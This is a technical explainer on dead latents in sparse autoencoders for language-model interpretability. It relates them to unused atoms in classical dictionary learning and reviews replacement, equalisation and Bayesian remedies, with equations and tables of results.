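# Dead latents and atom revival: what sparse coding research teaches about sparse autoencoders

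## Dictionaries, sparse autoencoders and what it means for a latent to be dead

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and updates that list at every layer. Researchers call the list at a given layer an activation vector. Its entries seldom mean anything on their own. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts lie along overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on activation vectors to separate these concepts. It contains a large set of directions, called the dictionary, and rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. When training goes well, many of the directions match something a person can name.

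Often, though, some directions in the dictionary never enter any sum. The hidden units that control them are called dead latents. They take up memory and computation, and the dictionary may lack whatever they could have represented. Signal processing engineers had the same problem decades earlier, when they began to learn dictionaries from data and found atoms (their word for the directions) that no data vector used. Their version is simpler, so it comes first.

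### The dictionary learning problem

Put N data vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Y. The task is to find a dictionary D, whose K columns are the atoms, and a code X, whose columns hold the weights that rebuild each data vector:

minimise ‖Y − DX‖² over D and X, with at most S non-zero entries in each column of X and ‖dⱼ‖ = 1 for every atom dⱼ.

Here ‖Y − DX‖² is the sum of all squared errors. A data vector's support is the set of atoms with non-zero weight on it, and S is the sparsity level. K usually exceeds the dimension of the data, in which case infinitely many codes rebuild a vector equally well, and the limit S singles out the useful ones.

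Under a hard limit on the number of non-zero weights, the unit-length condition is just a convention, because doubling an atom and halving its weights changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of non-zeros. Length matters in the many methods that replace the hard limit with a penalty on the size of the weights. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) explains that without a constraint, the atoms would grow without bound while the weights shrank, until the penalty had no effect. Unequal lengths cause a milder problem. Short atoms need large weights, which incur the largest penalties, so these atoms tend to be underused, according to *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006).

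The method goes back to 1996, when Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparseness could explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. Engineers at the time mostly used predefined dictionaries, such as wavelets, but Olshausen and Field learned theirs from patches of photographs. For each patch, their algorithm found the weights that best balanced accuracy and sparseness. After every hundred patches, it moved the atoms a small step down the gradient of the same objective. After about 400,000 patches, the 192 atoms had become localised, oriented patterns much like the receptive fields of real cells. The algorithm also recovered the components of artificial images that Olshausen and Field had built from a set they had chosen. Later authors call such a known set the generating dictionary. Whether an atom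 is right can be checked directly only in tests like this, where there is a known set to compare it with.

Most classical algorithms use alternating minimisation, which updates D and X in turn, because optimising both together is hard and optimising one with the other fixed is much easier.

With the dictionary fixed, the remaining task is to find the best S atoms and their weights for each data vector. Doing this exactly is NP-hard in general, so engineers use approximations called pursuit algorithms. A common one, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the atom that best matches the vector, fits its weight, and computes the residual (the part of the vector still unexplained). It then picks the atom that best matches the residual, refits the weights of all the atoms picked so far, and repeats until it has S atoms.

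With the code fixed, the atoms follow from least squares. The method of optimal directions, from 1999, updates them all at once with D = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ and then rescales them to unit length. K-SVD updates one atom at a time. It collects the data vectors whose support includes the atom, subtracts the other atoms' contributions, and replaces the atom with the single direction that best fits the remainder, adjusting the atom's weights at the same time. Aharon and colleagues warn against skipping the coding step to save time. The atom updates never add anything to a support, so the algorithm would be stuck with the supports it started from.

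Sparse recovery and dictionary learning are easy to confuse. In sparse recovery, the dictionary D is known and only the code X is unknown. Compressed sensing is a case of this in which an engineer designs D as a set of measurements. If the measurements are random, a sparse signal can be recovered from few of them, roughly S log K. In dictionary learning, both D and X are unknown. Mairal and colleagues observe that there are many theoretical results for sparse recovery but few for dictionary learning. Dictionary learning also has no unique solution, because reordering the atoms, or flipping the sign of an atom and its weights, gives an equally good one. Comparing two dictionaries therefore requires matching up their atoms first. Training a sparse autoencoder is dictionary learning, so a theorem about sparse recovery applies only once the dictionary is frozen, and then only to whether the right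 latents fire.

### From a search to a single pass

K-SVD's authors trained a dictionary of 441 atoms on 11,000 image patches. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. A separate search for every token would be very expensive at that size. A sparse autoencoder learns a shortcut instead. For an activation vector y it computes

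a = W(y − b) + c

z = σ(a)

ŷ = Dz + b

The matrix W is the encoder, c holds one bias per latent, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. D is the decoder, and its columns are the atoms. The network subtracts the shared bias b before encoding and adds it back after decoding. A latent is one hidden unit of this network, with pre-activation aⱼ. It fires when zⱼ is above zero. Its encoder row wⱼ determines when it fires, and its decoder column dⱼ is what it then adds to the reconstruction ŷ.

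Architectures differ mainly in σ. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. That alone does not make the code sparse enough, so the training loss adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the activations zⱼ, to the reconstruction error ‖y − ŷ‖². TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. This fixes the sparsity level, so the loss needs no penalty. Gao and colleagues drop the bias c in this version. JumpReLU learns a threshold θⱼ for each latent during training, keeps values above it unchanged, and sets the others to zero.

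The encoder thus replaces the search for the best code with one linear map and a cut-off. The resulting code can be worse, because the encoder computes every pre-activation from the full vector, regardless of what other latents already explain. In a pursuit algorithm, once an atom has accounted for part of a vector, the remaining atoms can only match what is left. Engineers already knew this trade-off from older transforms. *Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling* (Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad) describes taking inner products with the atoms and shrinking the results as simple and efficient but sub-optimal.

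Gao and colleagues measured part of the gap between the encoder's code and the best code in trained autoencoders. They froze the decoder, kept the set of active latents on each input, and re-optimised only the activation values. Reconstruction improved noticeably for both ReLU and TopK. For ReLU, the corrected values were larger on average, because the penalty on activations had pulled them towards zero. For TopK, the corrections were smaller and not consistently upward or downward. The experiment never let a different set of latents fire, so the full gap could be larger.

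A smaller difference is that classical weights can be negative, while latent activations in these architectures cannot. A sparse autoencoder therefore needs two latents to represent a direction and its opposite, where a classical dictionary needs only one atom.

| Classical sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Data vector, or signal | Activation vector |
| Atom | Decoder column of a latent |
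| No counterpart | Encoder row of a latent |
| Weights in the code, of either sign | Latent activations, zero or positive |
| Support | Set of latents that fire on an input |
| Sparsity level S | k, or the average count L0 |
| Pursuit algorithm | One pass through the encoder |
| Separate dictionary update | Gradient step on encoder and decoder together |
| Residual | Reconstruction error |
| Unused atom | Dead latent |
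| Replacement of an atom | Revival of a latent |
| Generating dictionary | The model's own features, if they form such a set |

The last row is the least certain. In a synthetic test, researchers construct the dictionary that generates the data, so they know it exists, but it is a hypothesis that a language model has a definite list of features, each with its own direction.

### Why an unused latent stays unused

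Suppose a latent's pre-activation on some input is −0.2. ReLU turns that into zero. If a small change to the encoder row raises the pre-activation to −0.19, the output is still zero, so the reconstruction and the loss stay the same. The gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder row is therefore zero on this input, so gradient descent can't use the input to update the row.

The chain rule makes this exact. Write r = y − ŷ for the residual on one input. Then the gradients of ‖r‖² for latent j are

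decoder column: −2 zⱼ r

encoder row: −2 (dⱼ · r) σ′(aⱼ) (y − b)

If the latent does not fire, the first line is zero because zⱼ is zero, and the second is zero because the slope σ′(aⱼ) is zero, however well dⱼ might match the residual. The sparsity penalty's term in the encoder gradient and the gradient for the bias cⱼ both contain the same slope, so they are zero too. A latent that fires on no input in the training data therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero on all its own weights.

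*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a latent can enter this state. Its pre-activation may be negative on every input. Under TopK, it may also be positive on many inputs but never among the k largest, in which case a slight increase still leaves the output at zero. A JumpReLU latent can similarly get stuck below its threshold, but the argument is a little less strict there, because training needs an approximate gradient for θⱼ, which can be non-zero for a latent just under its threshold.

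A dead latent can recover even though its gradient is zero. Gradients through the living latents still update the shared bias b, which shifts the dead latents' pre-activations. The pre-activations of competing latents can also shrink until a dead latent enters the top k. Simon and colleagues observe both kinds of recovery. Both depend on changes elsewhere in the network, and recovery through the bias can be very slow.

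The classical algorithms have the same problem. In the gradient version, the update to atom j is proportional to its weight times the residual, which is the decoder line above in different notation. Mairal and colleagues give a single-atom update that divides by the sum of the atom's squared weights, so an atom with an empty support causes a division by zero. K-SVD fits each atom to the data vectors that use it, and an unused atom has none. In the method of optimal directions, an unused atom leaves a row of zeros in X, so the inverse in the formula does not exist. Rubinstein and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which does exist but returns the zero vector for that atom.

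Still, an unused atom can return to use more easily than a dead latent. At the next coding step, the pursuit algorithm compares every atom, including the unused one, with the residuals, which will have changed because the other atoms moved. If the unused atom now points in a useful direction, the algorithm selects it. A dead latent can have an equally useful decoder column and stay inactive, because its encoder row must first produce a large enough value and that row is not moving. The classical remedy was to replace the unused atom with a badly represented data vector, but reviving a latent also requires fixing its encoder.

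### Dead, rare, dense and duplicate latents

A latent is dead if it has not fired on any input in a stated window of data. Some other latents look similar in a summary statistic but need different treatment.

Latents that fire rarely still get occasional gradients, but in practice they are hard to tell apart from dead ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, reports many apparently dead latents at low sparsity levels, especially in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train a series of nested dictionaries at once. These latents still fired occasionally, at intervals far longer than the window. *SynthSAEBench* interprets this as a sign of a poor local minimum, which is plausible when the generating dictionary is known. In a language model, the same firing pattern could also come from a latent that tracks something rare, and we can't tell which explanation is right from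 the firing rate alone.

Some latents are the opposite of dead and fire on a large share of inputs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether dense latents are accidents of training, they removed the directions spanned by these latents from the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. Hardly any dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equally large set of ordinary latents, dense latents did appear. So the density comes from the activations rather than from training, at least in the layer they tested, and some of these latents track recognisable things such as a token's position in its sentence. But Simon and colleagues show that where activations share a large constant offset, latents aligned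 with the offset fire on every input regardless of content.

Duplicate latents are harder to spot than dead ones. Two latents with nearly the same encoder row and decoder column both fire and both receive gradients, so a count of dead latents misses them, even though one of the two adds nothing to the dictionary. Sun and colleagues looked for such pairs among dense latents and found none. Instead, they found that dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In classical coding, such a pair would count as a duplicate, because a single atom with signed weights covers both directions. In a sparse autoencoder, each latent covers only one direction, so both are needed. An overlap measure that ignores sign, such as coherence, does not distinguish these opposite pairs from true duplicates.

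### Dead for how long?

No finite sample can show that a latent never fires, so "dead" always depends on how much data someone looked at. A training procedure treats a latent as dead, and tries to revive it, once the latent has not fired for a set number of tokens, called the dead window. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral, a larger model; the equivalent in tokens depends on the batch size. For evaluation, *SynthSAEBench* counts dead latents over a million samples. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), on autoencoders for medical search, counts a latent as dead if it fires on neither the training documents nor the training queries.

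The choice matters most for rare features. If a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it stays inactive through a window of N tokens is about e^(−pN). With a window of 10 million tokens, a latent that fires once per million tokens will almost never look dead. One that fires once per 10 million has a 37% chance of looking dead, and one that fires once per 100 million has a 90% chance. In real text, rare topics cluster, so a term may appear fifty times in one document and then not for a very long stretch. For the same average firing rate, clustering makes long gaps more likely, so latents for rare topics are more likely to look dead than the formula predicts.

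Using the same window is not enough to make two death rates comparable, because the rate also depends on k, the number of latents allowed to fire on each input. In *Explanations that Transfer*, raising k from 64 to 256 cuts the dead share of a 9,216-latent autoencoder from 29% to 4% under the same definition of death, because more latents fire at least once. A reported death rate therefore means little without the window and the sparsity level.

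## How classical algorithms replaced unused atoms

Researchers have dealt with unused atoms in three ways. Some algorithms replace each unused atom with a piece of the training data. Others adjust how atoms are selected during training so that all of them are used about equally often. Bayesian methods leave unused atoms alone and treat them as a sign that the dictionary is larger than the data require. Each approach assumes something about how often the true atoms occur, and the assumption matters most for rare ones.

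### Empty clusters in k-means

The practice of replacing unused atoms is older than dictionary learning. K-means clustering, called vector quantisation when used for compression, represents each data vector by a single prototype. The algorithm assigns every vector to its nearest prototype, moves each prototype to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. Aharon and colleagues describe this as an extreme case of sparse coding, in which each data vector uses only one atom, with its weight fixed at one.

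In k-means, a prototype that starts far from the data may not be the nearest prototype to any vector. It then has no vectors to average, so its mean is zero divided by zero. A common fix is to move it onto a data vector, often the one furthest from its own prototype. This can only lower the total error, because the chosen vector's error drops to zero and every other vector either keeps its prototype or switches to a closer one.

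Sparse coding keeps most of this guarantee. If a data vector, scaled to unit length, replaces an unused atom, that vector needs only the new atom, and all other vectors can keep their old codes. The best achievable error therefore falls. But pursuit algorithms only approximate the best code. When coding another vector, orthogonal matching pursuit might pick the new atom first because it matches well, and end up with a worse set of S atoms than before. Aharon and colleagues suggest comparing the new code with the best one on the old support and keeping the better, though they never needed this safeguard in their experiments.

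### K-SVD's clean-up rules

In symbols, K-SVD's update of atom j starts from the error that would remain without it:

Eⱼ = Y − Σ dᵢxⁱ, summed over all atoms i other than j,

where xⁱ is row i of X, the weights of atom i across the whole training set. It keeps only the columns of Eⱼ for data vectors whose support includes atom j. A singular value decomposition of those columns then gives the new atom (the first left singular vector) and its new weights (the first right singular vector times the largest singular value). Without the restriction to those columns, the fit would give atom j a non-zero weight on nearly every data vector and ruin the sparsity.

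K-SVD updates the atoms one at a time, so each update uses the results of the earlier ones. When Aharon and colleagues updated all atoms in parallel instead, the algorithm reached a poorer solution and typically needed more than four times as many iterations.

Like k-means, K-SVD gets stuck in local minima, and Aharon and colleagues found that two clean-up rules improved the results:

- **Usage.** If too few data vectors use an atom, relative to the size of the dictionary and of the training set, the worst-represented training vector takes its place, scaled to unit length. The algorithm measures how well each vector is represented without the atom that is about to go.
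- **Overlap.** If the absolute inner product of two atoms exceeds a threshold, one of them gives way to the worst-represented vector. This catches near-duplicates, which a usage count misses when both atoms are busy.

The paper gives no number for either threshold. Its justification is that training vectors far outnumber atoms and that "our model assumption suggests that the dictionary atoms are of equal importance". If so, each atom should appear in the support of about NS/K data vectors, and one that appears in far fewer has been badly trained.

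The premise holds by construction in their synthetic test. They generated 1,500 vectors, each from three atoms picked at random out of 50, so every true atom occurred about 90 times. Their face-image experiment allowed at most ten atoms per patch, so the average atom could appear in about 250 patches. They did not test whether the patterns in faces occur equally often.

Suppose training has correctly found an atom that belongs in only nine of the 1,500 vectors. A strict usage rule deletes it. The nine vectors are then badly represented, so one of them may well be used as the replacement. The next few iterations may learn the same atom again, and the rule would delete it again. Choosing the replacement from the worst-represented vectors favours rare content, since those vectors tend to contain whatever the dictionary lacks, but the usage test counteracts this by deleting atoms that are rarely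 used.

A copied training vector is also a poor initial atom. If the data really are sums of S atoms, the copy is a mixture of S of them, and later updates have to separate out a single atom. (Some later methods learn the new atom from many residuals instead.) If no other vector uses the copy, the updates can't do this, because the only relevant column of Eⱼ is the copied vector itself and the best-fitting direction is therefore the same vector. An atom can remain a copy of a damaged image patch for this reason. Even if the usage rule removes the atom, the patch may be copied again, because without that atom it is once more the worst-represented vector.

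### Replacement when the data arrive in a stream

Finding the worst-represented vector takes a pass over the whole training set. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) wanted to avoid such passes, so their algorithm in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* processes the data one vector or one small batch at a time. They recommend the common practice of replacing atoms that are never or very seldom used with randomly chosen training vectors. They blame such atoms mostly on very bad initialisation and report that random replacement solves the problem in most cases. For harder cases with a strong sparsity penalty, they suggest starting with a weak penalty and raising it gradually, though they did not do this in the paper. A weak penalty lets more atoms into each code, so more of them get updated.

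The online setting adds a complication. The algorithm does not store past codes. It keeps two running sums, A = Σxxᵀ and B = Σyxᵀ, where x is the code of data vector y, and computes each atom from them:

dⱼ ← (bⱼ − Σ Aᵢⱼdᵢ) / Aⱼⱼ, summed over all i other than j,

where bⱼ is column j of B. If the result is longer than one, the algorithm scales it back to unit length. The previous direction of atom j does not appear on the right-hand side. So if someone replaces a seldom-used atom but leaves its old entries in A and B, the next update rebuilds the atom from the old codes and most of the replacement is lost. Those entries have to go as well.

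Unused atoms also limit what Mairal and colleagues can prove. Their proof that the algorithm converges to a stationary point assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of A, divided by the number of steps, stays above a positive constant. An atom that no vector has used leaves a row of zeros in A, which makes that eigenvalue zero. They found that the assumption holds after a few iterations if the initial dictionary is reasonable, such as a handful of training vectors. The proof covers only the basic algorithm, without the purge.

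### How much replacement lowers the error

Irofti's *The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning* compares four ways of handling unused atoms. Irofti ran each for 50 iterations on 2,048 image patches of 8×8 pixels, with S = 8, and averaged the results over ten runs. The first method left unused atoms alone. The second replaced them with newly generated random directions, rather than the random training vectors that Mairal and colleagues recommend. The other two replaced them with the worst-represented training vectors, one during the update, as each unused atom came up, and the other in bulk after the update.

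The table gives the root mean square error for K-SVD and NSGK, a variant whose update also accounts for how the dictionary and the code changed since the previous step.

| Method | Atoms | No replacement | Random direction | Worst vector, during update | Worst vectors, in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD | 128 | 0.0294 | 0.0267 | 0.0191 | 0.0194 |
| K-SVD | 256 | 0.0291 | 0.0240 | 0.0168 | 0.0167 |
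| K-SVD | 512 | 0.0257 | 0.0177 | 0.0123 | 0.0110 |
| NSGK | 128 | 0.0250 | 0.0247 | 0.0206 | 0.0198 |
| NSGK | 256 | 0.0221 | 0.0226 | 0.0209 | 0.0176 |
| NSGK | 512 | 0.0168 | 0.0168 | 0.0180 | 0.0121 |

Without replacement, K-SVD gained little from a larger dictionary, presumably because many of the extra atoms were never used. Going from 128 to 512 atoms cut its error by only 13%, compared with 43% with bulk replacement. Two other relatives of K-SVD gave almost the same results as K-SVD.

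NSGK was the exception. Replacing unused atoms with random directions gave slightly higher error than no replacement at 192 and 256 atoms, as did substituting the worst-represented vectors during the update at 384 and 512 atoms. Bulk replacement gave the lowest error at every size. Irofti doesn't explain why. A plausible explanation is that NSGK's update relies on the dictionary changing only a little between steps, and replacing an atom partway through the update changes it too much.

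Irofti also observed that once an atom dropped out of use, no data vector ever used it again. This limits the advantage that unused atoms have over dead latents. An unused atom can return, but the other atoms have kept adapting to the data while it stayed the same.

These numbers are errors on the training patches, and they overstate the benefit of replacement. With 512 atoms, there are only four patches per atom. The rule copies the patches with the largest errors, and each copied patch has zero error at the next coding step, whether or not it resembles any other patch. Aharon and colleagues had 25 patches per atom and relied on a large training set when they argued that replacement prevents overfitting. Copying can't explain all of the gain, since random directions are not copies and still cut K-SVD's error from 0.0257 to 0.0177. But any extra atom that comes into use gives the code more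 freedom to fit the training data. Irofti did not test on held-out patches, which would show how much of the gain carries over to new data, or on synthetic data, which would show whether the replacements turn into true atoms.

### Making every unit fire equally often

Neural network researchers tried to prevent units from falling out of use. The problem arose in competitive learning, where only the winner, the unit whose weights are closest to the input, learns. In the worst case, one unit wins every input, and the lecture note *Balancing the competition* calls the others dead nodes. DeSieno's *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* credits Rumelhart and Zipser with two remedies from 1985. One was to move losing units towards the input too, but at a much lower rate. The other was to give each unit a threshold that rises when it wins and falls when it loses. DeSieno objected that moving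 the losers pulls the result towards the average of all inputs, and in 1988 developed the threshold idea into a "conscience".

With K units, the method keeps a running estimate pᵢ of the share of inputs to which unit i is closest. The unit that learns is the one with the smallest value of

‖wᵢ − x‖² − C(1/K − pᵢ),

where wᵢ holds the unit's weights, x is the input and C sets the strength of the correction. A unit that never wins gets a bonus of C/K and can beat units that are somewhat closer. Once every unit wins its share, the correction vanishes and the ordinary rule returns.

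DeSieno tested this on one-dimensional data concentrated near zero, with 15 units that all started at 0.5. With ordinary competitive learning, the units had still not spread properly after 32,000 inputs, but with the conscience they did within 3,200. In shorter runs without the conscience, several units never won. DeSieno then removed all data between 0.2 and 0.4. The units spread over both sides of the gap with the conscience, but without it a single unit crossed and won every input on the far side, where the data were densest. However, the correction never disappears completely, and it leaves units in dense regions slightly less sensitive than they should be.

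Competitive learning allows one active unit per input. Földiák extended the idea to sparse codes in 1990. As Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, summarise the network, connections from the input strengthen when both ends are active, connections between units push apart units that fire together, and each unit controls its own threshold. Neuroscientists call this kind of self-regulation homeostasis. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, use a closely related network and write the threshold rule as

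Δθⱼ = γ(nⱼ − p),

where nⱼ is the number of times unit j fires on an image, p is the target and γ is a small step size. If the unit stays silent, its threshold falls by γp on every image until something sets it off. Gradient descent gives a silent latent no such push. The unit's input weights do have the usual problem, since their update is proportional to nⱼ, but the threshold brings the unit back into use and the weights can then learn.

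Units trained with the same target firing rate still fired at different rates. Zylberberg and colleagues trained 1,536 units with a target of 0.05 spikes per image, then switched learning off and measured the rates on 50,000 image patches. The rates varied widely and roughly followed a lognormal distribution. The spread had settled after about 30,000 patches, so the sample was large enough to rule out sampling error as the cause. They attribute much of the spread to the finite size of the learning steps, which keep pushing each threshold a little past its proper value.

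*Role of homeostasis in learning sparse representations* (Perrinet, 2010) explains why sparse coding needs such a correction. The atoms that happen to learn first pick up the most salient patterns. Matching pursuit then selects them more often, and because only selected atoms learn, their advantage grows. Olshausen and Field's algorithm partly corrected this by adjusting the atoms' lengths until their weights had similar variances. That adjustment has no effect in matching pursuit, where selection depends only on an atom's direction.

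Perrinet changes the selection step instead. For each atom, the algorithm tracks zⱼ(a), the share of past inputs on which the atom's weight was no larger than a. It then selects the atom with the highest zⱼ, the one whose match is most unusual compared with its own past matches. A match of 0.2 from an atom that rarely exceeds 0.1 beats a match of 0.4 from one that often reaches 0.6. If an atom has gone unused for a long time, nearly all its past weights are zero, so almost any match puts it at the top. *Dictionary Learning with Equiprobable Matching Pursuit* (2016) builds on the same principle and also forces selection to be equally probable across atoms.

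Perrinet trained 324 atoms on 16×16 image patches, once with the correction and once without it. For any fixed dictionary, the correction makes each coding step worse because it skips the best-matching atom. But when Perrinet used plain matching pursuit to code 100,000 patches with each finished dictionary, the one trained with the correction had slightly lower error. Training without the correction had therefore ended in a local minimum. By the end of training, the functions zⱼ had become so similar that coding no longer needed them.

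The advantage was much larger in a second comparison, which rebuilt the weights from their rank order and counted log K bits for identifying each active atom. This comparison inherently favours equal use, since a fixed code length of log K bits is most efficient only if all atoms are equally common. The correction also eliminated the broad, texture-like atoms that appeared without it. Perrinet considers whether such atoms are genuine components of natural images but concludes that they reflect poor training.

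### Letting unused atoms set the dictionary's size

Since unused atoms never came back, Irofti points out, one could simply delete them. The approximation stays the same, and the dictionary takes less storage and computation. Bayesian nonparametric methods make this part of the model. In a beta process dictionary, the analyst starts with more atoms than the data should need, and each atom has its own probability πⱼ of occurring:

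πⱼ ~ Beta(a/K, b(K − 1)/K)

zᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(πⱼ)

yᵢ = Σ zᵢⱼsᵢⱼdⱼ + noise, summed over all atoms j

The switch zᵢⱼ determines whether atom j is active on data vector i, and sᵢⱼ is the atom's weight there. As the dictionary size K grows, the expected number of active atoms per vector approaches the finite value a/b, so most of the probabilities πⱼ are close to zero.

A typical fitting procedure samples the switches, weights, atoms and probabilities in turn. If an atom is currently active on m of the N data vectors, the expected value of its πⱼ is

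(a/K + m) / (a/K + b(K − 1)/K + N).

When m is zero this is tiny, so the atom will probably stay unused. Perrinet's runaway competition has the same form, but here the model uses it to infer the size of the dictionary, which is the number of atoms with m above zero. No data constrain an unused atom, so the sampler draws a new direction for it from the prior in every round. This amounts to random replacement, though a random direction in a high-dimensional space seldom fits anything well.

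In the model, some atoms are used more often than others. With b = 1 and a very large K, N data vectors should use about a(ln N + 0.58) different atoms. For a = 8, that is 66 atoms in 2,048 vectors and 115 in a million. As N grows, new atoms keep appearing, and those that appear later tend to be rarer.

### What happens to a rare atom

Suppose the average atom in a dictionary occurs in one out of 50 data vectors, but one true atom occurs in only one out of 10,000. If the threshold in K-SVD's usage rule is anywhere near the average, the rule removes this atom even if training has learned it perfectly. Replacing only atoms with no users at all, as Irofti did, is much safer, because the true atom only has to occur in the data on which the algorithm counts users. An online method that counts users over a few thousand vectors will often count none for this atom and remove it.

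Equalisation does more damage in this case. With a target of one in 50, a unit has to fire on 200 of every 10,000 vectors, but only one of those contains the atom. The unit's threshold falls until it also fires on 199 vectors without the atom, and its weights then learn mostly from those. Perrinet's rule has the same problem while its correction is active, because it also pushes every atom towards the same selection rate.

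A beta process dictionary can keep the rare atom if its pattern is strong enough. Switching on an atom of probability π lowers the log-probability by ln((1 − π)/π), which is 3.9 for the average atom and 9.2 for the rare one. Each time it occurs, the rare atom must therefore explain a bit more than twice as much squared error as the average atom, before counting the penalty on its weight.

Text fits the beta process picture better than the assumption that all atoms are equally important. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and there is little reason to expect a language model's features to be more evenly distributed. But treating unused atoms as spare capacity assumes that training would have used them if they could help. In Irofti's K-SVD runs, the plain algorithm left atoms unused even though replacing them cut the training error by about a third with 128 atoms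 and by more than half with 512.

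## Missing atoms that leave no atom unused

Most of the rules so far look for atoms that few or no data vectors use. But a dictionary can also lack true atoms while every learned atom is in regular use. In *Dictionary learning*, Schnass (2018) found how this happens by generating data from a known dictionary, training on the data from random starts, and examining the runs that missed true atoms. In those runs, two learned atoms had converged to the same true atom, and another had become a mixture of two true atoms.

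### Thresholding instead of pursuit

Schnass studied an algorithm named ITKrM, short for iterative thresholding and K residual means. Write φₖ for the true atoms and ψₖ for the learned ones. One iteration has four steps:

1. For each data vector y, compute the inner product with every learned atom and select the S atoms with the largest absolute values.
2. Find the combination of these S atoms that is closest to y, and subtract it from y to get the residual a.
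3. For each selected atom, add a + (ψₖ · y)ψₖ to that atom's running total, flipping the sign if ψₖ · y is negative. This is the residual plus the part of y that lies along the atom.
4. After the last data vector, scale each total to unit length. The results are the new atoms.

The first step, called thresholding, compares every atom with the full data vector, as the encoder of a TopK autoencoder does. Unlike in a TopK autoencoder, the atoms in ITKrM also serve as the encoder rows, and weights can be negative. Still, ITKrM's selection step is closer to an autoencoder's than K-SVD's is, which makes its failures more informative here.

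### Two copies and a blend

From a random start, ITKrM usually finds 90 to 100% of the true atoms in synthetic data. To see why it misses the rest, Schnass ran an experiment with 48 true atoms in 32 dimensions. No two atoms had an inner product above 0.18, so they were easy to tell apart. Each data vector combined two atoms with nearly equal weights and some noise, and each of the 25 iterations used 20,000 new vectors. ITKrM found 46 atoms from four of the ten random starts and 44 from the other six.

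The number of missing atoms was always even. For every two missing atoms, one learned atom was an equal mixture of both, and another true atom had two learned copies.

In the simplest case, ψ₁ = ψ₂ = φ₁, ψ₃ ∝ φ₂ + φ₃, and every other atom is correct. Schnass explains why training stays in this configuration by considering what a data vector might contain. The table assumes nearly orthogonal true atoms, weights of 1 or −1, no noise, and S much smaller than K.

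| True atoms in the data vector | Approximate frequency | Residual | Effect on the learned atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ | Most vectors | Zero | None |
| φ₁ but not φ₂ or φ₃ | S/K | Usually another true atom, crowded out by the second copy of φ₁ | Mostly averages out, because the signs are random |
| Either φ₂ or φ₃, but not φ₁ | 2S/K | ±(φ₂ − φ₃)/2 | Pulls ψ₃ equally towards φ₂ and φ₃ |
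| φ₂ and φ₃ with the same sign | S²/2K² | Zero | Reinforces ψ₃ |
| φ₂ and φ₃ with opposite signs | S²/2K² | ±(φ₂ − φ₃) | Slightly distorts whichever atoms fill the free places |

The third row matters most. When a data vector contains φ₃, its inner product with the blend ψ₃ is about 0.71. This is lower than for a correct atom but far higher than for any irrelevant atom, so thresholding selects ψ₃. The part of φ₃ along ψ₃ is (φ₂ + φ₃)/2, which leaves a residual of (φ₃ − φ₂)/2. Step 3 adds the two, which gives exactly φ₃. In the same way, a vector containing φ₂ contributes φ₂. Because φ₂ and φ₃ are equally common, the total is proportional to φ₂ + φ₃, so the step produces the same blend again.

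The mixture is equal only if φ₂ and φ₃ are equally common. If φ₂ were nine times as common as φ₃, the same sum would give nine parts φ₂ to one part φ₃. The resulting atom has an inner product of 0.994 with φ₂, so it would count as a correct copy of φ₂ under the strict 0.99 criterion that Schnass uses elsewhere, and the rarer φ₃ would be missing.

None of this is visible in usage counts. The blend covers two true atoms, so thresholding selects it about twice as often as a correct atom. When φ₁ occurs, thresholding usually selects both of its copies, so each copy is used about as often as a correct atom. K-SVD's usage rule would therefore keep the blend and both copies.

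An overlap check finds the two copies, but possibly not until late in training, because two learned atoms can both be converging to φ₁ while they still have little overlap. For example, (φ₁ + z)/√2 and (φ₁ − z)/√2 are orthogonal if z is a unit vector orthogonal to φ₁. Schnass used this idea to construct a starting dictionary with a coherence of only 0.52 from which ITKrM ended up missing 16 atoms. Once two learned atoms share a true atom, another true atom must be left without a learned atom. This missing atom then pulls the learned atom for its most similar neighbour towards itself, producing the blend.

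Schnass also proved that one iteration reduces the distance to the true dictionary by at least 4%, with high probability, if the learned dictionary has low coherence and is well conditioned, and each true atom matches its own learned atom much better than any other (by a factor that grows with log K). The theorem covers only a single iteration, because Schnass could not show that the new dictionary still meets these conditions. A dictionary with two copies of one atom violates them. Schnass only sketched a proof that the bad state is stable. In a later version of *Dictionary learning*, Pali and Schnass write that such fixed points "seem to exist" and leave the full proof to future work.

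### Why the replacement should come from the residuals

Once an overlap check has found the two copies of φ₁, one of them can be replaced. The obvious replacement is a random direction, which in high dimensions is nearly orthogonal to every true atom. If a data vector contains φ₂, the blend ψ₃ matches the vector far better than the new atom does, so thresholding never selects the new atom. The new atom has a realistic chance only when φ₂ and φ₃ occur together with opposite signs, because their combination φ₂ − φ₃ is orthogonal to the blend and leaves a place free among the selected atoms. Even then, the new atom must match φ₂ − φ₃ better than every other unselected atom does.

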